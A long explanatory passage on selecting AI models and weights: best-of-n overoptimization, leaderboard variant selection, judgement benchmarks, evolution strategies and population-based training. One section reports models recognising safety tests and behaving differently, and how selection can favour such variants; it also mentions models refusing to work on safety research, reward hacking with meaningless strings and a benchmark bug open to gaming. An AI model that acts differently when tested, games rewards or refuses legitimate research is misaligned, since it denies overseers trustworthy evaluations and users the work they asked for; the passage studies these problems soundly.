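Researchers measure that pressure by how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new procedure makes each answer it gives. For best-of-n it can be worked out exactly. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it beats 90% of the model's answers. Ordinary answers have ranks spread evenly over that range, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen answers.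 The average of log u is −1/n, so the result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The pressure grows slowly because each further unit requires nearly three times as many answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as n grows. People's ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for them. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on most of these labels. They then chose answers by the proxy's score and looked up the gold score. At first both rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the gold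 score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best n would be about 150, and going on to 60,000 would lose a third of the gain. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that regressional error alone can't explain the fall in gold score. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, as in the breeder's equation. So the errors must have been distributed differently,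 or one of the other three forms contributed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, which has log d in place of d inside the brackets, also described how often the trained model's answers won. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

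*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data to the formula. Its gold model has 70 billion weights and its proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. The gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed divergence. This formula fits the measurements closely (R² of 97% to 99%) and also holds for best-of-n. If it is taken literally and its constants are ignored, extra answers stop helping once n is about as large as M. More data raises the maximum gain slowly, and doubling the maximum reached with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The earlier curve turned down after its peak, whereas this one levels off, but both imply that a developer with a weak judge should stop early. Both studies used a model in place of people, so they don't show where real users' satisfaction would peak.

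### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests. The researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on the site, found that some companies had been testing many variants in private and could choose to publish only the best. Meta tested 27 for the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10.

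In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In a real test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlapped, and that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. They estimated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

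The two estimates appear to measure different things. The 50 points include real differences between variants, while the 11 points are luck alone. The breeder's arithmetic partly supports both sides. The two copies had intervals of about ±20 points, so each score had a standard error of about 10, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But with that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would still score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck, but they come from the same kind of visitor, so they don't correct the score of a variant that suits the site's visitors better than it suits other users.

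There is some evidence of this second problem. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply skipped the most interesting point, the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but one. Hiding the rest also removes the information readers need to correct the winner's score.

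### Judgement and consistency

Some qualities are hard to score because experts disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. There is no quick way to find out which proposals would have paid off, so the answer key is a set of researchers' preferences. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by a model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. At first, other researchers agreed with a rater's preference 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences in which the rater was strongly confident. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a large gap in ratings left 92 pairs, on which estimated human accuracy was 77%.

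Judging by the time allowed for each step, the ratings took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per usable pair. That is a lot of time for a test whose results have a standard deviation of about 5 points from chance alone.

The best model, Fable 5, got 60% right, narrowly better than chance, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a modest advantage over guessing. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Without that question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.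 If the commenter is right, even perfect agreement with the answer key would be weak evidence of which research is worth doing.

Other benchmarks of judgement have similar weaknesses. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations, which reflects real outcomes but takes months to appear, and which its creators suspect is a flawed measure. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found that the good design was usually on the same side in their own pairs of good and bad designs, so always choosing that side would have scored about 92%. Placing the designs at random reduced this to about 50%.

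Consistency is easier to score, but an average does not show it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, in 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times to estimate the chance that a model answers correctly on a single try and the chance that it gets all sixteen answers right when it attempts each of the four variants four times.

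| Model | Single try | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The first column doesn't determine the second. If Opus 5.5 made its errors independently, it would get all sixteen right only 23% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on certain questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

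The second column is probably the better criterion for a developer who wants dependable software, and it requires no extra runs. It also separates the models more clearly. If the two models' errors are treated as independent, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 is about four standard errors on single tries and between six and seven on all sixteen.

The figures still depend on choices about what to count. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail ordinary simple questions. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered the second figure for Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Individual raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the leading models got right on one try. Nobody measured how often one person would get all sixteen right.

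None of these tests replaces experience of using a model. Lambert's *Lecture 12* notes that two rival coding models released in the same week of February 2026 had almost equal benchmark scores, and that the differences that mattered emerged through use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly, while most user feedback has been negative. This is one writer's impression, but selection on a learned judge would tend to produce that pattern.

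### Models that recognise a test

A test is less valid if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report in The Decoder relayed by the news site AIAIAI.FYI on its *AI safety* page.

Selection can make this worse even if nobody intends it. Suppose that 10 of 100 variants always behave safely, another 10 do so only when they recognise a test, and the other 80 misbehave in half of all situations. A developer runs ten test scenarios and keeps the variants that pass them all. Each of the 80 has about a 0.1% chance of passing, so almost all the survivors come from the first two groups. Variants that recognise tests have gone from a tenth of the population to half of it, and their copies inherit the ability. Adding more scenarios of the same kind makes the results more reliable but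 doesn't filter out these variants, because they recognise the new scenarios too.

One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to engage with the safety research. A refusal leaves it unclear what the model would have done, so counting refusals as passes would favour variants that refuse. A developer can also compare how a variant behaves in the test and on similar requests from real users. If it misbehaves more often with real users, the test score is too favourable, whatever the reason.

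### A procedure for testing a criterion

A developer can look for most of these failures before and during a selection programme.

1. Keep a second measure and never select on it. It should come closer to the target than the criterion does, and its errors should have different causes. If a language model marks the answers, for example, people could rate a sample of them. It need not cover everything. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, a test of whether models can spot unsound research plans, with labels derived from reviews for 1,099 proposals and separate expert judgements for 327 of them. If the developer starts rejecting winners because they do badly on the second measure, it has become part of the criterion, and the programme needs a new one.

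2. Compare the two measures among the top scorers as well as overall. A weaker correlation at the top is normal. With a correlation of 0.8 overall, 0.4 to 0.5 in the top tenth is about what to expect, while a value near zero or below it is a warning. Thirty variants are too few to tell these apart with confidence, but a hundred will usually do. It also helps to plot the second measure against the number of variants tested or rounds completed. When it stops rising while the criterion keeps going up, further selection is probably wasted or harmful.

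3. Refresh the tasks. New tasks in each round prevent lucky passes from building up, and close variants of old tasks show whether a winner has learned the skill or only the example. Some tasks should stay private throughout. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld 432. New tasks from the same source won't reveal a mismatch with real use, so some should come from recent users.

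4. Inspect the winners by hand. If 5% of a winner's passes are undeserved, reading 60 of them at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is also worth scoring a few deliberately useless entries, such as an empty answer, a very long one, or a program that always picks the first option. If any of them does well, the criterion needs repair before the next round.

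## Selecting over model weights with evolution strategies

Once a developer has a trustworthy criterion, they must choose which part of the system to change. For the weights of a language model, the usual selection method is the evolution strategy (ES). It uses the copies' scores to adjust the original model, then discards all the copies, including the best one, which an animal breeder would keep.

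### The algorithm

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, each round has five steps.

1. Draw noise. For each of N copies, draw one random number per weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call the list for copy i εᵢ.
2. Perturb the weights. Copy i gets the weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the changes.
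3. Score the copies. Run every copy on the same tasks and record its score Rᵢ.
4. Normalise the scores. Subtract the copies' average score from each Rᵢ and divide by their standard deviation. The result, Zᵢ, is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the rest.
5. Move the original. Multiply each noise list by its copy's Zᵢ, average the results, and add this average to θ after multiplying it by a step size α:

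new θ = θ + (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

For example, take a model with only two weights, currently 2 and 3. Suppose its score is 100 minus ten times the squared distance from the best setting, which is (2.2, 3). The program has no access to this formula, only to the scores. The original model scores 99.6. With σ = 1 and four copies, the draws might come out like this:

| Copy | Noise | Weights | Score | Normalised score |
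|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 83.6 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (3, 2) | 83.6 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, 4) | 75.6 | −1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (1, 2) | 75.6 | −1 |

The weighted noise adds up to (4, 0). Dividing by four and multiplying by a step size of 0.1 gives (0.1, 0), so the new weights are (2.1, 3) and the score rises to 99.9. Copies with a higher first weight did better, so the first weight goes up. The changes to the second weight cancel out. All four copies scored at least 16 points below the original, so keeping the best of them would have made the model much worse.

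The program needs each noise list three times: to make the copy, to undo the change, and to calculate the update. Each list is as large as the model, so storing thirty lists for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 420 gigabytes. The program avoids this by storing only the seeds and regenerating the noise from them. Qiu and colleagues regenerate it one layer at a time, so they need extra memory for only one layer. Gradient training usually has to hold the gradients and many intermediate results in memory as well as the model.

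### Results on the arithmetic puzzle and beyond

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They used 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every model. Each copy attempted 200 puzzles per round for 500 rounds, for a total of 3 million answers per model. They tested the models on 2,000 separate puzzles.

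The experiments compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far the model can change in each step and usually trains a second network to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no second network. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. All methods used the same total number of answers.

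| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES's lead depends heavily on which reinforcement-learning software it is compared with. With Qwen-2.5-3B, PPO reached 20.1%, an older implementation of GRPO reached 32.5% at best, a newer one reached 37.8%, and a revised method called Dr.GRPO reached 43.8%. With the smallest Qwen model, the older GRPO implementation reached 0.5% and the newer one 13.0%. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for the older implementations but used default settings for the newer, stronger ones, so tuning might have improved the newer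 ones' results.

Later results suggest that the reinforcement-learning baseline in Qiu and colleagues' comparison was weak. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same ES code. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, ES reached 15.2%, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues got, but GRPO reached 37.6%, more than twice the best reinforcement-learning result in the earlier paper. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO scored 56.4% and ES 53.0%. These are the highest scores at any point during training, which somewhat favours both methods, but that can hardly explain why only GRPO did so much better than in the earlier paper.

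On tasks other than Countdown, ES and reinforcement learning perform about equally well. Abdi and colleagues also compared ES with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored slightly higher in five of the six comparisons. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, three ES versions scored 76.6% to 80.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and three published reinforcement-learning models scored 78.0% to 80.6%. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores across five models on school-level word problems of 72.1% for plain ES, 73.3% for GRPO, and 73.5% for a version of ES that focuses more on difficult questions. So ES's large lead on Countdown doesn't support a general claim that it learns better, but these results show that a method many researchers had dismissed for large models can roughly match the standard one.

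The evidence that ES is less prone to reward hacking (raising the reward in unwanted ways) is even weaker. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong enough. Models trained with ES never did, even without a penalty. The researchers argue that a trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights won't score well across many perturbed copies. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to tricks that still work after small changes to the weights, and the training set contained just two questions.

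### Why thirty copies can be enough

Thirty random changes to 7 billion weights contain very little of the direction that would improve the model. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much by splitting each noise list into a part along the gradient, which is the direction of steepest improvement, and a part at right angles to it.

The useful parts reinforce each other in the update. Copies that moved up the slope tend to score above average, so the update adds their noise, and it subtracts the noise of copies that moved down, which also pushes the model up. If the scores contain no other noise, the useful movement averages α, however many copies there are. The other parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving a sideways movement of about α√(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With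 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit it moves in a helpful direction.

Most of this sideways movement does little harm because most directions barely affect the score. In a simplified form of the approximation that Dailey and colleagues use, the expected gain from a round is

gain ≈ αS − α²C/2N

where S is the part of the slope that the scores can detect, and C measures how sharply the score bends downwards, added up over all directions. N appears only in the second term, so more copies reduce the harm from sideways movement but don't increase the useful movement. In tests on small Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-weight model, the gain per round levelled off at about 30 copies. This holds for a fixed step size, and by the same formula a larger population would allow larger steps.

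If all the weights mattered about equally, C would be enormous and 30 copies would make almost no progress. Rechenberg's pessimistic result from 1971 came from test problems of that kind. The effective dimension is the number of directions that noticeably affect the score. It seems to be far smaller than the number of weights when a developer fine-tunes an already competent model.

Evidence for this comes from measuring how far the weights move. If the score didn't depend on the weights, ES would be a random walk, and after T rounds the model would be about α√(Td/N) from where it started. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using 30 copies and α = 0.00075. For 100 rounds the formula gives a distance of 86.8, and they measured 87.3. For 400 rounds, spread over four tasks, it gives 173.7, and they measured 173.0.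 If the score had constrained the weights in many directions, the distance would have grown more slowly. Accuracy on Countdown still rose from 20.5% to about 75% in the first 100 rounds, while the weights were moving almost at random.

The same geometry explains how a model can improve even when all its altered copies perform worse than it does. With the usual settings and 7 billion weights, each copy is about 84 units from the original, while the update moves the original by less than 8. The harm from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times smaller for the update than for a copy. In Dailey and colleagues' experiments on Sudoku and Countdown, the share of copies that beat the original fell almost to zero partway through training, but the original kept improving.

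Smaller noise produces some copies that beat the original, but training goes worse. Tiny changes to the weights flip individual answers erratically, and when the noise is very small, these flips hide the real differences between copies. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the original towards only the best of 30 copies, with a step of the usual length. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average, which uses all 30 scores.

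### Larger populations and training from scratch

Training a language model from random weights takes many more copies than fine-tuning does. This is very slow with ordinary noise, which gives each copy its own large table of weights. A GPU works fastest when it multiplies one large table by many inputs at once, but with separate tables it spends much of its time fetching them from memory.

EGGROLL, the narrow-table method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced, avoids this. Each copy's table is the shared table M plus a small change, σABᵀ, where A and B are narrow. The chip can multiply the inputs of all the copies by M together, then add a small correction for each copy, which takes little compute, by multiplying its input first by A and then by Bᵀ. For models with a billion weights and large populations, EGGROLL trained about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES and reached 91% of the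 speed of simply running the model. Even if each change is as narrow as possible, the average of a thousand of them can alter a table in a thousand independent ways, so the combined update need not be narrow.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a whole-number language model from scratch, and it reached 3.40 bits per byte on new text. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts each character, so lower is better. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, reached 3.58 when they trained it with backpropagation.

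This shows that ES can train a network that is hard to train with gradients, but not that ES is the better way to train language models. The two models had different designs, and the Transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the more elaborate versions that developers normally use. Both results are poor, since good language models need less than one bit per byte on ordinary English. For fine-tuning existing models on reasoning tasks, Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO, much like ES with 30 copies.

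### Forgetting and solution coverage

A direction that has no effect on the Countdown score may still affect the model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by about 10% from its best value with ES but stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 rounds, the ES weights were about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as the GRPO weights. ES had changed nearly all of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% of them practically unchanged.

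Stopping earlier would probably have avoided most of the damage. The model was close to its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling. The normalisation step is a likely reason. It stretches the scores to the same spread in every round, so the update is about as large when the copies differ only by luck as when there is still something to learn. Running ES after the score has levelled off therefore adds drift for almost no gain.

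Hoy and colleagues found milder forgetting in a larger model. They trained the 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks in a row, with 100 ES rounds for each. ES lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points with ES and lost 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 rounds per task, the ES model did better on each task alone but forgot much more of the earlier tasks. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did, a smaller ratio than Abdi and colleagues found.

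Hoy and colleagues also moved the original model the same distance in random directions. Its scores on general tests fell about as much as they did along the ES direction, which suggests that the drift itself lowers the scores. They then mixed the ES and GRPO weights in different proportions, and the mixtures did about as well as the two trained models. So both methods had found parts of the same broad region of weights that perform well, with ES much further from the original model.

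*Beyond the Best Guess*, which tested models with several attempts per problem, seems to suggest the opposite. Across models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning usually did as well as ES or better with a single attempt, but on school-level word problems ES typically caught up at two attempts and led with more. With enough attempts, some of the original models overtook their reinforcement-learning versions, but none overtook its ES version. The table below shows how many problems a 7-billion-weight mathematics model gained or lost the ability to solve through training.

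| Test | ES gained | ES lost | Reinforcement learning gained | Reinforcement learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely, which can lead the model to almost never take other correct routes. On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. ES left more variety in the answers, which also helped with majority voting.

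These results are compatible with the forgetting studies because they measure different things. *Beyond the Best Guess* tests mathematics problems after training on mathematics, while Abdi and colleagues, and Hoy and colleagues, test skills that the training didn't touch. On present evidence, ES changes a model's outputs less than GRPO does on the skill being trained, but more on other skills. Hoy and colleagues measured both changes using the KL divergence. After training on Countdown, ES had changed the answers to Countdown puzzles less than GRPO had (0.21 against 0.38). But when they went on to train on mathematics, the answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 with ES and only 0.01 with GRPO. Results varied widely between runs, though the medians show the same contrast.

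Model size may explain some of the remaining differences, since forgetting was worst in small models and larger ones may have more room to absorb random changes. But size can't be the whole explanation. In Hoy and colleagues' single run with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as ES training moved on to three other tasks, while the 4-billion-weight Qwen model dropped about 10 points on average. The two families differ in more than size, and nobody has yet measured forgetting across several sizes of one family with everything else fixed.

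Population size is an even more obvious thing to vary. Both forgetting studies used 30 copies. By the random-walk formula, 3,000 copies would cut the drift to a tenth for the same step size and number of rounds. EGGROLL makes populations that large practical, so this should be fairly easy to test. An outside replication of *Beyond the Best Guess* would also be useful, because the paper comes from the same company laboratory as the work by Qiu and colleagues, and for the larger models it compares the laboratory's own ES runs with reinforcement-learning models that others had published.

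### When ES is worth choosing

ES is most attractive when the criterion depends on several answers together. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used it to improve self-knowledge, meaning how well a model can tell whether it knows a fact. They asked each copy a question, such as which city the singer David Soul comes from, and asked in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer. The score depended on whether the two replies were consistent.

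Backpropagation can't carry an error from one conversation to the other, because no chain of calculations connects them. ES doesn't need that connection, since it uses only a final score for each copy. ES is a simple option here, but reinforcement learning could also be used, by giving both replies the joint score and making the words in each more or less likely.

Park and colleagues give one point for a correct answer and another for a correct self-assessment, because if the score rewarded only agreement between the replies, a model could get full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it doesn't know.

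To measure the result, they use d′ (d-prime), a statistic from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correct answers that the model labels as known, the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it labels as known, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Rates of 69% and 31% give a d′ of about 1, which is considered moderate. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, so labeling more answers as known doesn't by itself raise it. Training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen-2.5-3B, and the share of wrong answers among those labeled as known fell from 54% to 30%. Most of the improvement came from a small share of the weight changes, as expected if the effective dimension is low.

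The same approach could work for other criteria that no single answer can satisfy, such as getting all four versions of a question right or finding at least one correct proof in a hundred attempts. ES also suits models with whole-number weights, and developers whose hardware has enough memory to run a model but not to train it with gradients.

It is less clear whether ES needs more computing than GRPO. Hoy and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds of ES took 3.7 times as much arithmetic as their GRPO runs, and 300 rounds took 11 times as much. But Sun and colleagues report that their improved ES needed less time and memory than GRPO, even though it changed all the weights and GRPO trained only an adapter. Arithmetic and running time can differ because ES is easier to spread across machines, but the number of rounds and copies matters at least as much.

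When answers are marked simply right or wrong, a developer who already has reinforcement learning working has little reason to switch to ES unless the system will make several attempts at each problem. Anyone who uses ES should track a few unrelated skills during training and stop when the main score levels off. Halving the step size or using four times as many copies halves the drift per round. The extra copies take more compute but don't slow the learning, as a smaller step does.

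## Selecting among training runs and combining their models

Unlike an evolution strategy, which doesn't use gradients, population-based training (PBT) improves the weights with gradient training and uses selection to decide which training runs continue and with what settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low and can fail if it is too high. Developers usually search for good settings by starting many runs with different settings and keeping the best, which uses most of the compute on poor settings, or by finishing one run before adjusting the next, which can take weeks.

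### How population-based training works

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues start many runs in parallel with different random weights and settings. In a typical version, each run then repeats five steps.

1. Train with gradients for a while under the current settings.
2. Evaluate the model on the criterion.
3. If the run is in the bottom fifth of the population, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a random run from the top fifth.
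4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
5. Continue training from the copied weights.

Nothing restarts from scratch, so the whole search takes about as long as one training run.

PBT also produces a schedule instead of one fixed setting, because the settings change during training while the weights carry over. Tracing the final winner back through its ancestors gives the sequence of settings that produced it. For a model that translated English into German, the learning rate started small, jumped about a thousandfold, and then gradually fell, much like the schedule experts had worked out by hand. To test whether the changes mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues took the settings PBT had reached by the end of training on a set of 3D games and used them unchanged for whole runs. These runs did worse than PBT.

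Copying weights can help even when no single setting is good enough. In a toy example, a model has two numbers, both starting at 0.9, and its score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One run's settings let it shrink only the first number, and the other run's let it shrink only the second. Trained separately, each run gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. When the weaker run copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly changes its own settings, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, which lets each run build on progress that its own settings could not have made.

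On the 3D games, with 40 runs, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance with PBT and 93% with an equally large random search. On four Atari games, with 80 runs, the averages were 181% with PBT and 147% with random search. A smaller experiment on four of the 3D games tested versions of PBT that copied only the settings or only the weights. Each version beat random search on some games and lost to it on others, while full PBT beat it on all four.

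Some of the benefit comes from luck during training. An agent that happens to find a goal early learns from it, and its copies inherit what it learned. Unlike a lucky score, this advantage doesn't disappear on retesting. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that population methods can significantly improve reinforcement learning even when they don't tune any settings.

### Settings that pay off too quickly

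PBT compares runs during training, so it favours settings that raise the score soon. This can lead it to choose a poor learning rate schedule. Lowering the learning rate usually raises the score immediately, because the weights stop jumping around. But good schedules often keep the rate high for much of training, and PBT may delete a run that does this because it scores worse than the others until late in training.

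Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify. They trained new networks with the schedules that each method had found. PBT's schedules gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the runs into groups. One group works like ordinary PBT and selects for current accuracy. A second group selects for weights that improve quickly when trained with the first group's settings. To measure this, evaluator runs copy a network from the second group, train it with the settings of the best run in the first, and record its accuracy along the way. The program compares two networks' accuracy curves only from the point where both have reached the same accuracy. If one network then climbs from 60% to 66% in the time the other climbs from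 60% to 63%, the faster one counts as better, even if it started lower. When an evaluator's network clearly outperforms its target run in the first group, the target copies that network's weights. More groups can be added in the same way, each preparing weights for the next.

FIRE PBT's schedules gave 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned one. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will finish better. It also needed 50 runs to match an already published schedule, although 22 runs gave 76.0%. It should be more useful for new tasks without a known good schedule. On two simulated walking tasks, it learned faster and reached higher final scores than both PBT and random search.

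Engineers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, had the same problem with networks that improve late. They split the population into niches, with networks competing only within their own, and gave unusual networks a bonus (Chen, 2019, *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*). Their network for detecting pedestrians and cyclists still found over 99% of them and made 24% fewer false detections than its hand-tuned equivalent.

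### Eight language models trained together

Developers seldom used PBT on language models until recently. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning with a verifier in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. Their method, PBPT, trains eight copies of a model, and they compared it with eight independent runs of the same model. In most experiments, each run had four chips for 66 hours.

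Settings affect speed as well as quality. A run that writes sixteen answers per puzzle takes longer per step than one that writes four, so comparing the latest results would favour whichever run had used more compute. PBPT instead compares runs at equal running time. For example, it compares a run that has been going for ten hours with each peer's most recent result from that peer's first ten hours.

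PBPT also has stricter conditions for replacing runs than the original method. Only runs in the bottom quarter, two of the eight, can change. Such a run copies the weights of a stronger run if it trails the best score by more than 5% of that score or the standard deviation of the population's scores, whichever is larger. It then keeps each of its own settings or copies the stronger run's, with equal probability, and perturbs some of them. If the gap is smaller, but at least about 2% of the best score, the run keeps its weights and only perturbs its settings. Below that, it continues unchanged.

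When the best score is 75%, these thresholds are at least 3.75 and 1.5 points. On the puzzle benchmark Enigmata, each score came from 229 puzzles with two answers each, so chance moves it by about 2 points. A gap of 1.5 points can easily be noise, but changing settings by mistake does little harm. It makes sense to demand stronger evidence for a replacement, because a mistaken one throws away trained weights.

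Xu and colleagues used those 229 validation puzzles only to compare runs. They trained on 161,213 other puzzles and reported results on a separate 998. They also had to repair the benchmark. In one family of sliding puzzles, a programming error had left about half the boards with no solution, so a model could have earned half the marks by always answering "no solution". Selection could spread a trick like that to every run in a population.

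The table gives test accuracy on Enigmata during the last fifth of training. The best and worst runs are the ones with the highest and lowest validation scores.

| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Independent runs | 75.40% | 78.00% | 73.03% |
| Tuned | Selection, no mutation | 77.73% | 77.76% | 77.54% |
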